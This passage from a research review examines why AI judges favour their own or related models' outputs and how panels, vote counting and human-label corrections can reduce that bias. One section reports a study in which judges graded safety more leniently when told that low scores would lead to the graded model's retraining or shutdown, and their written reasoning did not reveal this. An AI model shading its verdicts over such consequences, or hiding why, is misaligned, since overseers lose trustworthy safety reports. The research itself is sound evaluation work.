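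Self-recognition can explain favour towards related models only if the judge also mistakes a relative's text for its own. Data from Panickssery and colleagues hint at this. When GPT-4 saw one XSUM summary at a time, it scored 0.64 at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's, 0.56 for Claude 2's, and only 0.53 for those of its relative GPT-3.5, where 0.5 means that it could not tell them apart. On CNN/DailyMail, though, Claude 2's summaries were about as hard for GPT-4 to tell from its own as GPT-3.5's were.

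The preference leakage experiments described earlier are evidence against recognition as the cause. Judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs but did no better than chance at identifying those models' answers. A judge might still react to traces of authorship that it can't report, but that would be hard to distinguish from a preference for familiar text.

### Changing the judge from the inside

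Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by altering a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and three outside models decided by majority vote which was better. The team averaged the judge's activations separately for biased and unbiased choices, then subtracted the biased average from the unbiased one. They added the result, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the judge made its choice. In a second method, they used optimisation to adjust a vector until the judge switched to the better summary.

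The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice. In the two steering rows, the prompt contained no information about who had written the summaries.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, by averaging | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training on preferred answers | 49% | 11% | 8% |

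A good correction would reverse only the choices in the first column. Steering by averaging reversed nearly as many right choices as wrong ones, so it seems to push the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary whatever its merits. To do that without labels, it must act on something that tells the two summaries apart. That could be authorship, but it could equally be style or predictability. This was also a single small model, which changed some of its verdicts when the summaries swapped places. (The team discarded those pairs.)

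### Is familiar text easier to predict?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. To measure how predictable an answer is to a judge, a researcher feeds the answer to the judge and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The researcher then averages the logarithms:

log-probability per token = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

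An average log-probability closer to zero means more predictable text. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is (−0.22 − 0.69 − 1.20)/3 = −0.71, the same as if each had a probability of about 0.49. Perplexity, the measure used in the language studies, is the same quantity on another scale, where an average log-probability of −0.69 is a perplexity of 2.

Awuni and colleagues measured the log-probability per token that each judge in their four-family panel assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. No judge in this panel graded its own text, so the own-family average covers only answers from related models.

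The team then added predictability to their regression, measured as the difference in log-probability between the two answers. The same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. This means the odds of a judge favouring a related model over an unrelated one were about 35% higher before the adjustment and 12% higher after it. The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006). A separate measure of how similar the answers were in meaning and general style did not predict the verdicts.

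The 61% fall in the coefficient doesn't mean that predictability causes 61% of the favouritism. Suppose Gemma's training rewarded answers that open with a short summary. Gemma models would then write such openings, and the Gemma judge would both predict them well and mark them highly because of that training. Predictability would not affect the marks, yet adding it to the regression would shrink the family coefficient because it correlates with those openings. Predictable text may also deserve its marks if it is clearer or more often correct.

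Other problems could make 61% too low. The first 400 characters only roughly represent a long answer, so the regression may leave some of the effect of predictability in the family coefficient. As with the human labels, adding a useful predictor may also have enlarged the other coefficients, which would make the family coefficient's fall look smaller.

Predictable answers gained almost as much support when they came from an unrelated model family (a coefficient of 0.142) as when they came from the judge's own (0.152). Recognition can't easily explain why a judge prefers predictable text from an unrelated family, but either predictability or shared standards could.

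Pombal and colleagues' results give less support to predictability as the explanation. They sorted answers into quarters by perplexity, so that each judge's own answers competed with others that were about equally predictable. If predictability alone explained self-preference, the self ratio would be 1 within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter it was 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be useful. Predictability probably isn't the whole explanation for code, although each quarter covers a wide range of perplexity and a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable ones within it.

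The two studies are compatible because one measured how much judges favoured related models on open questions, where style can decide a verdict, while the other measured self-preference on tasks where the judge had to find a mistake.

### Shared standards and blind spots

Answer length mattered much more on code than on medical answers or IFEval. The self ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. On medical answers it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no trend. Longer programs have more places where a mistake can go unnoticed, and a judge may be especially likely to miss a mistake that it made itself. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models with similar mistakes also fits this explanation.

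A shared wrong conclusion can't explain all of the favouritism. In the tests that replaced a judge's wrong answer with another model's, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own answer when both had reached the same wrong result, so the reasoning or wording must have made the difference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested for shared standards using a task that removed differences in wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

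A judge that chose and marked by the same standards should have favoured its own selections. The average favour was 0.003 points, after controlling for the quality of the selections and the leniency of the judges and excluding two judges whose marks barely varied. This counts against the idea that shared taste in content is enough to produce favouritism. But the models chose elements for their usefulness and marked them for qualities such as originality and coherence, so the standards may have differed between the two tasks. The paper also treats the result as evidence against familiarity as a cause, which goes too far because every selection used the same stock sentences and none was in a judge's own words.

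### What happens when the prompt names the author?

Experiments with names keep the text fixed and change only the stated author. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) is the most useful because it measured the effects of both text and name in current models. In its first study, three judges marked four human-written documents from 0 to 10 under file names such as "Document_from_Claude". Each judge marked every combination of document and name 152 times. In the second study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models each wrote texts from the same 30 briefs, and the judges marked them with and without names.

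| Judge | Own family's text, no name | Own family's name on its own text | Own family's name on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | +0.05 |

The first column shows the extra mark each judge gave its own family's text, after allowing for the judge's leniency and the writer's quality. The other columns compare the family's name with the two rival AI names. For the GPT and Gemini judges, the text had a much larger effect than the name. Claude marked down its own family's text, which none of the four explanations predicts. Popov's design doesn't separate self-preference from favour towards relatives.

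The effect of a name varied much more between documents than the averages suggest. With the Claude judge, Claude's name lowered one human-written document's mark by 0.56 points compared with rival names, and raised another's by 0.75. For the second document, the effect also depended on how the text reached the judge. Compared with no name, Claude's name raised the mark by about 0.7 points when the text arrived through one service, had no effect when Popov supplied it in a different software setup, and lowered the mark by about 0.3 when the judge opened an uploaded file. A test on a few documents could therefore find almost any name effect.

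Telling a judge that an answer is its own has a more consistent effect. In the story experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that it had marked almost equally when it saw no label. They then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, and all ten judges showed the same preference. Six of them both raised their marks for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Actual authorship had no effect on the marks, but the matching guaranteed this result.

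Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a smaller effect, with an average gap of 0.105 points on a seven-point reliability scale across 40 model versions. In a separate test, the models corrected every wrong answer regardless of its label. That is reassuring, but because the models missed no mistakes, the test could not detect a difference between labels.

In pairwise comparisons, swapping the labels that identify each text's source can reverse a judge's preference. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for its own summaries on the XSUM dataset fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference barely changed on either dataset.

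"Your own" may produce more favouritism than a brand name because a judge can interpret it without being told which model it is. A model called through a bare API may not connect the name "Claude" with itself. Brand names also carry reputations, which can help or hurt an answer whoever the judge is. AI judges don't seem to favour AI authors as a group. Popov's three judges scored texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than the same texts with human names. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), several judges agreed less with statements attributed to a language model than with unattributed ones, but the shifts were under 1%.

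Many studies hid the models' names from the judge, so names can't explain the favouritism they found. Names matter where a file name, a log or a self-refinement prompt reveals which model produced the output.

### Do judges respond to the consequences?

A strategic judge would grade differently if it knew the consequences of its grades. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. They added a sentence to some prompts saying that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of borderline answers that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to release. The judges didn't mention these consequences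 in their written reasoning, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

The overall pattern is somewhat weaker than it looks. The team counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but these include comparisons with no change, some of them on refusals that a judge had never called unsafe.

The study also didn't test whether judges favour related models, but it allows a rough check because Qwen2.5-72B both wrote the safe answers and served as a judge. On one benchmark, warnings about consequences lowered its rate of "unsafe" verdicts on its own safe answers by 2.7 percentage points on average. The drop was 0.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, an unrelated judge. With 150 answers, the difference is about three verdicts, far too few to suggest favouritism.

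### Taste, information or strategy?

These explanations roughly match those for favouritism among sports judges. Predictability and shared standards resemble taste. A judge may also have better information about a related model, in that it can read that model's style more accurately.

Information is a poor explanation for favouritism on checkable tasks. A judge that understood its relatives better should catch more of their mistakes, but the two Claude judges wrongly passed code that had failed its tests more often when the other Claude model wrote it than when an unrelated model did. Strategy is unlikely when the prompt hides the author's name, though the experiments with labels and consequences show that marks can depend on more than the answer. Taste in the broad sense fits best, since judges favour related models' text even when it is unnamed, and often when they cannot identify it. It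 is still unclear whether they like the text because it is predictable or because it meets standards they learned in training.

Awuni and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle this by varying how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed. A researcher could take correct answers from several model families and write each in two ways, one more predictable to a Qwen judge and the other to a Gemma judge. Both judges would mark both versions, and the researcher would calculate the gap between each judge's two marks. Subtracting one judge's gap from the other's, as in the language comparison, would remove the effect of any difference in how well the versions read.

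Wording that is predictable to a Qwen judge will probably also sound like Qwen, so predictability and recognition are hard to separate. The researcher should therefore ask each judge, in a separate prompt, who wrote each version, and repeat the marking with true and false author labels. If marks follow the wording, regardless of who wrote the original or whom the judge names as the author, predictability is the likely cause. If they follow the judge's guess about the author, recognition is more plausible. If the judge still favours the original author after both rewordings, that would point to shared standards in the content. Favour that appears only with a label would come from the name.

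## What a panel does to the bias

Researchers often respond to biased judges by combining marks from several judges. Verga and colleagues proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), their panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. A panel should weaken favouritism because a judge related to the system being graded has only one vote among several. How much it weakens depends on which models are on the panel and how their marks are combined.

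### Averaging the marks

In a plain average of four judges, each judge's bias counts for a quarter of its size. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, the average same-family lift was 6.7 points. If only one of four judges is related to any candidate, with a lift of that size, the panel's average favours its relative over the other candidates by about 1.7 points.

Adding four more unrelated judges would halve this advantage to 0.8 points. Adding just a fifth judge from the same family as the first would instead raise it to 2.7 points.

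A balanced panel, in which every candidate has one related judge, removes the favouritism that all families share but not the differences between them. If the lifts were equal, all the candidates would gain equally and the ranking wouldn't change. In this panel, the lifts ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. If each judge takes its extra support equally from the three other families, Gemma ends up about 1.9 points better off against Llama than it would with fair judges.

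Averaging does nothing about a taste that every judge shares. If all four judges overrate a style by 5 points, so does their average.

### Taking a vote

With a majority vote, a related judge's vote affects the result only when the other judges are evenly split. Suppose each unrelated judge passes a bad answer with probability q, independently of the others. On a panel of three, the two other judges split with probability 2q(1 − q). On a panel of five, the four others split two against two with probability 6q²(1 − q)². The table shows the effect when favouritism makes the related judge 10 percentage points more likely to pass the answer.

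| Chance that each other judge passes the bad answer | Rise in the panel's chance, three judges | Rise in the panel's chance, five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 30% | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 3.8 points |

Averaging the verdicts would pass on 3.3 points of favouritism with three judges and 2.0 with five, whether the case is clear or close. A vote therefore reduces favouritism more than an average does when the right verdict is obvious, and less when the case is close. A small bias is also most likely to change a judge's verdict in close cases.

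When the other judges tend to make the same mistakes, they split less often, so the related judge has less influence. But the panel also lets through more of the mistakes that the other judges share.

### Dropping the highest and lowest marks

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Liu and Shen show that on figure skating's nine-judge panels, it removes very little of the typical bias of a judge who marks a favourite too high.

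In their model, each judge's mark equals the true quality plus an independent random error, and one judge adds a premium for a compatriot. A plain average would raise the compatriot's score by a ninth of the premium. Liu and Shen calculate how much of that rise survives the trim:

pass-through = average rise in the trimmed mean / (premium / 9)

For a tiny premium, the pass-through is 100%. The judge's mark has a 7/9 chance of being kept, and each of the seven kept marks counts for 1/7 of the result instead of 1/9. Since 7/9 × 1/7 = 1/9, her mark has the same average weight as it would without the trim.

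A larger premium makes the biased judge's mark the highest more often, so the trim drops it more often. But each time it does, it keeps an honest high mark that it would otherwise have dropped. If the premium is so large that the biased judge's mark is always the highest, the trim removes that mark and the lowest of the eight honest marks. The remaining seven average about 0.2 standard deviations above the true quality, which is the most one judge can add.

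Real premiums are well below the size at which trimming works. In Liu and Shen's data, 97% of the premium's effect remains after trimming for the median judge, and 87.5% remains for a judge at the 95th percentile. Trimming removed a substantial share only in the most extreme of the cases the ISU had investigated.

The same argument holds for a panel of four AI judges, where trimming the highest and lowest marks leaves the middle two. A slightly biased judge's mark has a 2/4 chance of being kept and then counts for 1/2, which again gives a weight of one quarter. Trimming therefore does little to reduce a slight bias, though it protects against a judge that is wildly wrong.

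Krumer and colleagues found that freeski judges stopped showing significant favouritism after their federation introduced trimming. Trimming cannot explain this by arithmetic alone, because it doesn't change the individual marks. The judges may have changed how they marked. A judge model without information about how a program will combine its marks has no basis for making a similar change.

### Redrawing the Olympic panels

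The ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan shows how much the choice of panel can matter. A French couple beat an American couple by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. The French judge sat on both panels and put the French couple ahead by 5.74 points in the rhythm dance and 7.71 in the free dance. In the free dance, five of the eight other judges had the Americans ahead. The American judge sat only for the free dance. The typical spread of marks in the rhythm dance was 3 points, so one judge could add at most about 0.6 points to a trimmed score, which was more than the 0.46-point margin.

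Thirteen judges were available. The ISU draws nine for the first part, and the other four judge the second part together with five drawn from the nine. This allows 90,090 pairs of panels, and Liu and Shen scored all of them. Judges who actually sat keep their marks, with a small adjustment for the new panel. For a judge who did not sit, the simulation starts from the average mark of judges with no medal contender, then adds the usual premium for that judge's country and subtracts the usual penalty for close rivals. Most versions also add random disagreement.

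The table shows how often the French couple leads each part when the simulation includes that disagreement.

| Judges on the panel | Rhythm dance | Free dance |
|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

Including both judges doesn't give the same result as excluding both, because the French judge's real marks moved the result more than the marks simulated for the American judge. Similarly, biases on an AI panel don't cancel out when graders raise their own group's scores by different amounts.

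Across all the redraws, the ice dance title changes hands in 45% to 57% of cases, with the 57% coming from the version without random disagreement. Some of these changes would happen even with fair judges, because honest people disagree and the contest was close. Liu and Shen therefore ran another simulation with honest disagreement only, in which the title changed in 32% to 34% of redraws. The fair comparison is with the 45%, which also includes random disagreement, and it leaves about 12 percentage points for bias. That figure is approximate because the honest simulation treats the official scores as the couples' true quality, and those scores include the French judge's marks.

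The women's title changed hands in 20% to 27% of redraws of the panel, compared with 14% to 19% when honest disagreement was the only source of variation. The champions in the men's and pairs events won by more than ten points, and no redraw changed those results. The choice of panel can change the winner of a close contest, and close contests are also common on AI leaderboards.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

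The benefit of a larger panel depends on whether its judges make different mistakes. To measure this, a researcher records a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right, then calculates the correlation between each pair of judges' records. If k judges have the same error rate and a mean error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

variance of one judge's error × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

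For n independent judges it would be the variance of one judge's error divided by n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. With perfect correlation they are worth one.

Kohli applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

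9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Adding judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets and simulated how accurate each panel would have been if its judges had made the same kinds of mistakes independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
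|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one predicted by the simulation. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's typical errors from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

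The sentence tasks probably exaggerate the problem, because people disagree about many of the items. If 55 of 100 people choose one label and nine models choose the other, the method records nine shared errors where there may be none. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the shortfall. The comparison with the best judge also puts the panel at a disadvantage, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers.

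In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found almost the same number of effective votes in a larger panel. Their 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported claims such as "color: silver". The error correlation was 0.53 between judges in the same family, 0.34 between judges in different families, and 0.36 on average, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. "Same family" here means one model answering under different prompts, a closer relationship than two models from one developer. In Kohli's main test, different models from one developer had a correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair came from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60).

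Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly beat its best member, with an accuracy of 95.0% against 92.1%. Some of that lead may be an artefact of the labelling. For 89% of the products, the team accepted the existing label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so a single judge that correctly disagreed would count as wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%, about the same size as the panel's lead. Still, the team's comparison of three-judge panels supports mixing families. Panels of three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts.

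### More votes don't always mean better verdicts

The effective number of votes measures how much judges' mistakes overlap, not how many they make. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
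| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges had the fewest effective votes but gave the best verdicts. On another dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. Adding weaker judges that make different mistakes can help, but it doesn't always.

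Choosing frontier judges from several developers did not make their errors more independent. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models, but only 0.07 between frontier and small open-weight judges.

The figure of 0.56 may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes real mistakes on 4% of pairs. The judges will then appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for the small open-weight judges. That is little reassurance about the frontier judges, because the small ones make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

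Overlapping mistakes can also make a lead look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not independent. In one example, treating them as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just past the usual threshold of 1.96 for a significant difference. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is not significant. The two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of resampled sets of 100 pairs for one category of questions, and in at most 2% for mathematics.

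### Correlated errors and favouritism are different problems

A panel can have correlated errors without favouritism, or favouritism without correlated errors.

If nine identical judges all miss the same subtle bugs, whichever model wrote the code, their nine votes carry no more information than one, but they don't favour any model. Adding or replacing copies won't improve the verdicts or change the ranking.

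Now imagine a Qwen judge and a Llama judge comparing answers from their two families. The Qwen judge is wrong on 20% of the pairs, always because it chose Qwen's worse answer. The Llama judge is wrong on a different 20%, always in Llama's favour. They never make a mistake on the same pair, so their error correlation is −0.25, and the formula gives

2 / (1 − 0.25) = 2.67 votes

Measured in effective votes, two heavily biased judges appear to be worth more than two fair judges with independent errors. This is right in the sense that their biases cancel when the panel averages their marks. But if the Llama judge left the panel, nothing would offset the Qwen judge's bias, so the high number of effective votes would be misleading. We therefore can't infer favouritism from a low number of effective votes or rule it out from a high one.

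### A committee of five families

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a majority vote reduces self-preference. Their committee had one judge from each of five model families, and each judge was also a candidate. They compared each judge's self ratio (how much more often it wrongly passes its own failures than those of unrelated models) with the same ratio for the committee's vote. The results on code follow.

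| Candidate | Ratio when it judges itself | Ratio when the committee votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Four of the five ratios fell significantly. On the instruction-following test IFEval, three ratios fell and two hardly moved, but none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio, for example, fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but the margin of error was very wide. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel reduces self-preference without eliminating it.

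The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least on code. The second half is less certain because, as noted earlier, judges from every family tend to miss GPT-5's mistakes. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so its self-preference is unlikely to explain the whole 4.18. The difficulty of spotting mistakes may also explain why the ratio fell to 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B, which showed no meaningful self-preference to begin with. Its failures are probably more obvious, so a competent committee catches more of them.

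There is good evidence that the committee's judges share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at items that all twelve candidates had failed, so any "pass" verdict was a mistake. If the judges made these mistakes independently, they would agree no more often than chance predicts. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code, on a scale where 0 means chance, so they tended to pass the same failed items.

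The team also examined which committees work best, and attributed the best results to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, a mix of model families. Their regression across 2,497 possible committees doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which leaves out the effect of voting. More accurate members were also associated with higher ratios in that regression. How to choose a committee's members is still an open question.

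### When a different panel picks a different winner

Awuni and colleagues measured how often the choice of judges changes the result, using the combined verdict of all four judges as a balanced reference. The verdict of a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates differed from that reference in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family.

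These figures count every change, whatever its cause. Any two panels will disagree sometimes, because judges have different standards and make mistakes. The study has no control panel that swaps one unrelated judge for another, so it can't show how many of the changes come from favouritism.

The results for single judges suggest that ordinary disagreement plays a large part. The Qwen judge disagreed with the balanced panel in 22.1% of comparisons, and the Gemma judge in 58.3%. Their lifts were nearly the same, at 7.6 and 8.4 points, so favouritism can't explain the difference in disagreement rates. The Gemma judge mostly chose by the order of the answers, so few of its verdicts were stable.

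The size of the lift supports the same conclusion. On a given pair, a related judge's support for its relative is about 5 points higher than an unrelated judge's. Turning a loss into a win adds 100 points of support, and turning a loss into a tie adds 50. An average shift of 5 points therefore means favouritism changes roughly 5% to 10% of that judge's verdicts, and some of those changes won't alter the panel's outcome. Favouritism probably accounts for less than half of the 18.5%, though this is only a rough estimate.

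A better estimate would use the direction of the changes. Ordinary disagreement should help the related candidate about as often as it hurts, while favouritism should only help. Suppose that, of the 18.5%, 11.5% moved towards the related candidate and 7% moved away. Disagreement would explain about 14 points, 7 in each direction, and the remaining 4.5 would be the net effect of favouritism. Awuni and colleagues plan to release all 9,312 judgments, which would be enough for this calculation.

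## Correcting scores and choosing judges

A panel of judges weakens favouritism but doesn't remove it, so researchers also need to correct scores or choose which judges to count. They can leave out judges related to the model being graded, subtract an estimate of the bias, calibrate the judges with human labels, or balance the model families on the panel.

### Leaving out related judges

The easiest remedy is to ignore a judge's marks for candidates from its own family. But this can distort the ranking if the judges differ in leniency. In this invented example, three candidates from different families all deserve 70 points. Judge A marks everyone 6 points too high, judge B is neither lenient nor strict, and judge C marks everyone 6 points too low. Each judge also adds 3 points for its own family's candidate.

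| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average of all three | Related judge left out | Left out, leniency corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 70 | 64 | 71 | 67 | 70 |
| B | 76 | 73 | 64 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 76 | 70 | 67 | 71 | 73 | 70 |

The full panel scores every system 1 point too high but correctly ties them. Leaving out the related judges puts C 6 points ahead of A, because A loses its most lenient judge and C loses its strictest.

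The solution is to estimate leniency first, using only the six marks for unrelated candidates. A regression with one effect per judge and one per candidate gives leniencies of +6, 0 and −6, and subtracting them turns all six marks into 70. The regression assumes that leniency averages zero across the panel. If the true average is different, all the scores shift by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

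Pairwise judges can't be lenient to everyone, but excluding judges from comparisons that involve their own family removes more verdicts than it would if they scored answers individually. A comparison between Qwen and Llama loses both the Qwen judge and the Llama judge, which is half of a four-family panel. Awuni and colleagues dropped 2,328 of their panel's 4,656 order-averaged verdicts this way and report that the families' estimated strengths stayed the same to four decimal places. This is suspiciously exact, because losing half the verdicts should change the estimates slightly by chance alone.

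Excluding related models also requires knowing which models are related. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers from 20 other models. They left out GPT and Gemini models to avoid family bias, but included two Gemma models, which Google also makes. Models with a secret tie through distillation would be even harder to exclude.

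### Subtracting an estimated bias

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating favouritism with a regression and subtracting it from the judge's scores. In their illustration, subtracting the self term of 0.25 makes the judge's score for its own answer equal to its score for an equally good answer from an unrelated model. This correction keeps every judge on the panel and adds almost no work per answer once the estimate exists.

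The team says that the correction applies to new outputs "with similar characteristics", but a new model's outputs may differ. Suppose a judge likes long answers more than people do, but its own family's models write short ones. The marks they lose for length can offset the judge's favouritism, so the regression may estimate a bias of zero. If the family's next model writes long answers, the judge will overrate it and the correction will leave its scores unchanged.

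The estimate may not carry over to other tasks either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on logical correctness than on other dimensions, while Mistral Large showed more on faithfulness. The Qwen judge described earlier had a lift of 7.6 points on chat prompts but −2.8 points on writing advice. Subtracting 7.6 points from the writing-advice results would have left Qwen about 10 points below the support that the other judges gave it.

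The estimate can also include false favouritism caused by noisy human ratings, and subtracting that part would take away credit that a strong model family had earned. Subtraction is therefore safe only with a recent estimate from the same task and similar models.

### Combining human labels with AI verdicts

AI verdicts are cheap but biased, while a small set of human labels gives an imprecise score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to combine them called prediction-powered inference. A judge marks every answer and people mark a random sample of them. The corrected score is

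average AI mark on all answers + average of (human mark − AI mark) on the sample

The second term corrects the judge's average error, including any taste that all AI judges share. Excluding or balancing judges can't do that.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend doing this separately for related and unrelated candidates, and for each aspect of quality. They use a variant of the method from *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). This invented example shows why the separation matters. The judge marks 1,000 answers in each group, and people mark 100 of them.

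| Candidates | Judge's average | Judge's average error on the sample | Corrected separately | Corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.0 | +0.8 | 7.2 | 7.45 |
| Unrelated | 7.0 | +0.3 | 6.7 | 6.45 |

A single correction of 0.55 lowers both groups' scores equally, so the related candidates keep their 1-point lead. Separate corrections for each group reduce the lead to 0.5 points.

The savings in human labels depend on how closely the judge's marks follow people's. A refinement called PPI++, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), adjusts how much the AI marks contribute. With plentiful AI marks and the best weight, the number of human labels needed falls to a share of

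1 − (correlation between human and AI marks)²

At a correlation of 0.65, 58 labels with the judge are as informative as 100 without it. At a correlation of 0.4, 84 labels are needed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found correlations above 0.4 on completeness and helpfulness, the dimensions where people agreed most, so the savings may be modest.

Measuring favouritism this way takes many human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chat models. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on the other 32% or so, and each disagreement reverses the winner. A researcher would then need about 1,100 human-labelled comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the judge's error is 6.7 points larger for relatives. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people score 2,000 answers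 would cost $5,000 to $7,500, whereas their two AI judges cost $78.

Most versions of the method assume that past results don't influence which pairs of models people see. Leaderboards that use earlier results to choose the next pair therefore need a different version, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes one.

### Balancing the panel

When there are no human labels, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues add that no candidate's family should dominate the panel. As shown earlier, even a fully balanced panel cancels only the favouritism that all the families share.

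Balancing the panel lowers its quality, because it must include a judge from every family, however poor that judge is. The Falcon judge, which declared a tie in most of its comparisons, would have given Falcon's answers little support. Awuni and colleagues left it out, so Falcon's answers had no related judge. On a leaderboard with dozens of developers, most have no suitable judge, so it is better to correct for leniency and then exclude related judges.

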